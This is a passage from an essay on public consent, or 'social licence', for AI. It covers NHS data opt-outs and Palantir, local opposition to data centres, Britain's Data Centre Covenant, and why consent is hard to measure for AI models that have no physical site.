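Patients had little say in any of this. The pandemic collection left out people who had opted out through their GP, but NHS England did not apply England's separate national opt-out because of an exception for work on the pandemic. People who had used only the national opt-out could therefore still be in Foresight's training data. MedConfidential accepts that the exception was legitimate for genuine Covid research, so whether NHS England wrongly overrode these refusals depends on the same dispute over what the project was for.

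One person's opt-out protects, at best, only that person's records. Many opt-outs together give patients leverage, because English health data is valuable for its completeness. Chris Tomlinson, Foresight's lead researcher, said that a model meant to benefit all patients must be trained on data covering all conditions, and that research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases. If the people who opt out differ from those who don't, the data also becomes less representative.

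In September 2026 the health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir, an American data company that works for the NHS, was leading patients to opt out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*, reports that opt-outs rose by roughly 60,000 in four months. That increase equals about a thousandth of the people in Foresight's training data, so for now the opt-outs are more a political warning than a threat to research.

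Palantir's consortium won a £330 million contract in 2023 to run the Federated Data Platform, which links hospital information such as waiting lists and discharge plans. Ministers promised MPs that "GP data will not be part of the national platform". Campbell (2026), in *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data*, describes messages that the campaign group Foxglove obtained and the Guardian reported in November 2026. In February, a Palantir executive had sent the then health minister a note that called the case for joining GP and hospital data "unarguable" and warned that opponents would exploit the earlier promise. Nicholson (2026), in *Palantir's NHS platform expands into GP patient data sharing*, reports that data from five GP surgeries was going into the platform by September, though a promise about the "national" platform may leave room for local arrangements. Stan (2026),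 in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*, reported in July that NHS England had admitted its paperwork failed to disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data. According to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*, the government nevertheless extended the contract in November, to March 2029, while it seeks new bids. The single patient record in the government's Health Bill could matter more in the long run. Each practice is currently the data controller for its own patients' records, and Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, warns of a proposed shift in control from clinicians to politicians. If the bill takes that control from practices, GPs will lose much of the standing that allowed them to halt Foresight.

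## AI companies, data centres and public consent

Few people have the kind of power over an AI company that GPs had over Foresight. Since 2022, though, consultants, academics and the head of Microsoft have argued that AI companies need public permission as well as legal permission.

### How the term reached AI

Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills (2022) argue in *Society won't trust A.I. until business earns that trust*, an essay in Fortune magazine, that following principles of "responsible AI", which several companies had by then published, is not enough. All three worked for Boston Consulting Group, whose clients included some of the companies they discussed. Their main example is the contact-tracing app, which in 2020 was supposed to warn people who had been near somebody with Covid-19. Apple and Google developed the technology responsibly and it worked, but the apps failed in the United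 States. Candelon and colleagues blame people's distrust of companies and governments that collect personal data, though they offer no evidence to rule out other causes.

Candelon and colleagues conclude that a company must earn a social licence before it deploys an AI system and then keep it. The licence depends on fair and transparent algorithms, on benefits that stakeholders agree are worth the costs, and on trust that the company will take responsibility for its algorithms' decisions. To earn it, they say, a company should identify its stakeholders, tell them about risks as well as benefits, explain how the system works, keep humans in charge of it and plan for its effect on jobs. Companies also need a legal licence from government and an economic one from investors, the same three licences as in the pulp-mill study. Unlike that study, the essay contains little about how a public refusal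 could affect what a company does.

Capasso and Umbrello (2023), in *Big Tech Corporations and AI*, start from a different worry about the largest technology companies, which were moving into public services (Amazon's Alexa had begun to offer NHS health advice) and might come to influence public policy and research. They take the social licence from the literature on mining and propose it as a practice that these companies could adopt. They ask the companies to form partnerships with AI researchers, public institutions and civil society to support the United Nations' goals for sustainable development. This remedy is odd because the Alexa arrangement was already a partnership with a public body, and a partnership restrains a company only if the other partners can overrule it or manage without it.

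By 2026 the argument had moved from algorithms to data centres. In March, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes of the World Economic Forum warned in *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence* that local opposition was already blocking permits and influencing investment. They ask companies to plan for a data centre's neighbours from the outset by matching its electricity demand to what the grid can supply, keeping household bills stable, managing water responsibly and involving residents early. They present public trust as a competitive advantage, the same commercial reasoning that Owen and Kemp criticised in mining.

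Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had made a similar point at Davos on 20 January (Angelo, 2026, *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet*), though he spoke of "social permission" rather than "social licence". PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We will quickly lose even the social permission to take something like energy". He meant that the public would not let companies use a scarce resource to generate tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, unless the tokens improved matters such as people's health. On this view, permission depends on whether AI is useful to the world, whereas Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes put more weight on how a company treats its neighbours. A company could easily meet only one of these conditions.

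### Data centres and their neighbours

A data centre is a warehouse-like building full of computers. It is the part of the AI industry that most resembles a mine, because it occupies a site, needs permission to be built, draws on local electricity and often water, and mostly serves people who live elsewhere.

A data centre also employs few people for its size. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, gives the example of a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland that could hold ten data centres. Its developers expect it to create 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million invested. A pulp mill could count on some loyalty because it was its town's main employer, which a data centre seldom is.

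In the United States, opposition grew very quickly. *Q1 2026* (2026), by the research firm Data Center Watch, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. This roughly matched the total for the whole of 2025. The widely repeated $130 billion figure includes delayed projects, so some of them may still go ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

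By March, several large technology firms had already signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, named after the households and businesses that pay electricity bills, and Microsoft had its own Datacentre Community Pledge. Bills were a common grievance. Fortune quotes one resident complaining that when a utility improves its infrastructure for a developer, the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility".

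On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, four communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centres. In those communities, developers of the banned data centres now lack both a social licence and legal permission.

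Towns that hold such votes usually already have organised opposition, so the results probably overstate hostility elsewhere. Still, in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. The pledges did not satisfy voters in these towns, but nobody knows how the votes would have gone without them.

Tax breaks made it harder for companies to win public support for data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state close to $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, had called for an end to the exemption. A community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had connected these tax breaks with the closure of their schools. Talarico's victory is weak evidence of what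 voters think about data centres, since people vote for a senator for many reasons, but it gives opponents an ally with power over the industry.

### Britain's Data Centre Covenant

The British government wants far more data centres. It estimates that the country will need 6 gigawatts of capacity for AI by 2030, while Clark and colleagues put the current capacity of all the country's data centres at about 2 gigawatts. *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) describes a government struggling with opposition from people who live near new data centres.

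Alpaca Communications' *Powering the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), a report on a YouGov survey backed by the trade body techUK, found that Britons' support for data centres was conditional. People wanted to know what the buildings were for, how they would be powered and what the local area would gain. Using renewable energy raised support the most. The report also treats the public's ignorance of data centres as an opportunity for developers to "own the narrative", which is closer to public relations than to seeking consent.

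In October 2026 a taskforce of large technology companies published a blueprint for British leadership in AI and warned that time was running out. Woollacott (2026) reports in *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* that success would depend on working more closely with local leaders and communities. Buller (2026) writes in *Buckle Up! The Great Data-Centre Revolt Is Coming to the UK* that the industry thinks it has 12 months to persuade Britons to accept data centres.

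Days after the blueprint, on 28 October, the government published HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) alongside its Budget. The covenant contains five tests:

- **Electricity bills.** A data centre should cover any energy costs it creates, so that households and other businesses do not pay them, and should make credible commitments for the grid capacity it requests.
- **Local investment.** Developers of "strategic" data centres should agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, to pay for such things as transport, parks and town centres. The sum should reflect the size of the development.
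- **Environment.** New sites should use little public water and pass on their waste heat where somebody nearby can use it. For every unit of electricity that the computers use, a site should need no more than 0.3 units for cooling and everything else.
- **Jobs.** Developers should create lasting local jobs, fund apprenticeships and favour British suppliers.
- **Security.** Operators should provide reliable computing for the NHS and other public services, and work with the national cyber security authorities.

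The first four tests cover much of what opponents of data centres complain about. Some demands that residents once made at public meetings, such as making developers pay for their own power lines, now appear in a government document as conditions of official help. Protest led to official rules for British Columbia's pulp mills too, but those rules were compulsory.

The covenant is voluntary, but a developer that wants the government's extra help must have a "strategic" project and meet the tests. In return, ministers will reserve grid connections for the project, including capacity that other developers have given up, and look for places where it could connect before 2030. They will also help it take over connection contracts from other data centres. A few "exceptionally strategic" sites may generate their own power, for instance with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. Bot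 Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) points out that the government has not yet defined "strategic", put a figure on local investment or set a penalty for failing a test.

*'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) takes its title from a criticism of the covenant by Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres in Scotland. The article also covers Ireland, where data centres used 23 per cent of all electricity by 2025 and long queues for the grid led to a temporary halt on new connections around Dublin. Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament, says developers responded by building gas-powered sites. Campaigners fear that Britain's provision for on-site power will have the same result. The government replied that it expects data centres to use clean power and will allow exceptions "only in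 extremely limited circumstances".

Jones is right that a developer that can manage without the government's help can ignore the tests without consequence. But few can, because access to the grid is a key bottleneck for the whole industry, and a condition on something developers badly want can work almost as well as a rule. The conditions are weaker once a site has its connection, because ministers then have little left to withhold if the operator neglects its promises.

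Public reporting may help at that stage. Strategic sites should report their energy and water use every year, which would give neighbours the kind of figures that truckers' neighbours lacked. Residents elsewhere often lack such figures. Bot Mutiny reports that the authorities in Texas sealed the water records of 36 data centres under a law meant to protect families' privacy.

The covenant gives communities a say in how a developer spends its money on them, which may help residents who want a park, but no say in whether the developer builds. Other reforms have made data centres harder to refuse, so residents who oppose one have less power than before. English councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres when they decide planning applications, and a developer can choose to have a minister decide instead.

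### When there is no site

People can use a trained AI model from almost anywhere. It has no local community around it, and no planning committee rules on its release. The people it affects are scattered and mostly don't know one another, which makes it hard for them to agree on what to demand.

It is hard to say who has a stake in AI. Candelon and colleagues tell companies to start by identifying their stakeholders. For a system that sorts pallets at the delivery company DHL, they name employees and shareholders, and for self-driving cars they list owners, drivers, regulators and society. A general-purpose chatbot may help with homework, legal contracts and medical questions, so it would have too many stakeholders to consult.

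People must also notice a harm before they can object to it, as the pulp-mill study found. Smoke from a mill has an obvious source, but many harms from AI are difficult to see. Candelon and colleagues say that a fair recruitment system should give the same score to candidates who give the same answers on different days. A rejected candidate sees only one score, so they cannot check whether it does. Finding the fault would require comparing thousands of decisions, which usually only the employer or the software company has.

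National polls show that many Americans disapprove of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults held that view in October, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. It also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

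Yet more than a billion people worldwide use AI. Neither the polls nor the number of users shows whether the public has granted or refused a social licence. The polls are about AI in general, but someone who thinks the technology is moving too fast may still be content for a hospital to use it on X-rays, and may object strongly to one company's plans and not at all to another's. Objecting to AI in a poll also has no consequences for a company.

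The number of users is no better as a measure of consent. Some people use AI because their employer requires it or their competitors use it, and others because a company added it to software they already had. Like the Ecuadorian villagers who depended on an oil company, they cannot easily refuse. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to the company's next model or its data centre. Many of the people AI affects, such as rejected job candidates, never chose to use it. A useful survey would have to ask the people affected about a particular use, on stated terms, and find out whether they were free to refuse.

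Defenders of the comparison with mining can reply that people without a local permit to contest can still exert pressure. Users can do so when a product needs many of them. The contact-tracing apps were lawful and backed by governments and two of the world's largest companies, but such apps are of little use unless a large share of the population installs them, so Americans could defeat them by not installing them. Workers can obstruct a system that depends on their cooperation, which is presumably why DHL's employees were on the list.

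These levers are weaker when a model sells well without the support of the people who object to it. A company that sells a hiring system to employers doesn't need the goodwill of job candidates. If a tenth of a chatbot's users left in protest, the company would lose money, but the product would work as well as before for everyone else.

Courts and voters have more influence over AI when it depends on something physical. According to Bot Mutiny, a California judge ruled in September that Imperial County should not have approved an AI data centre of nearly a million square feet without a full environmental review. Companies need such buildings to train and run large models, so people who distrust AI can oppose it by contesting its use of land and power. Some people who voted in November may have had this in mind, but others were surely thinking of their water and electricity bills, and ballots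 do not record voters' reasons. A local ban also has limited reach. Piqua has kept data centres out of the town, but its residents can still use models that run elsewhere, and employers can still use those models to reject them for jobs.
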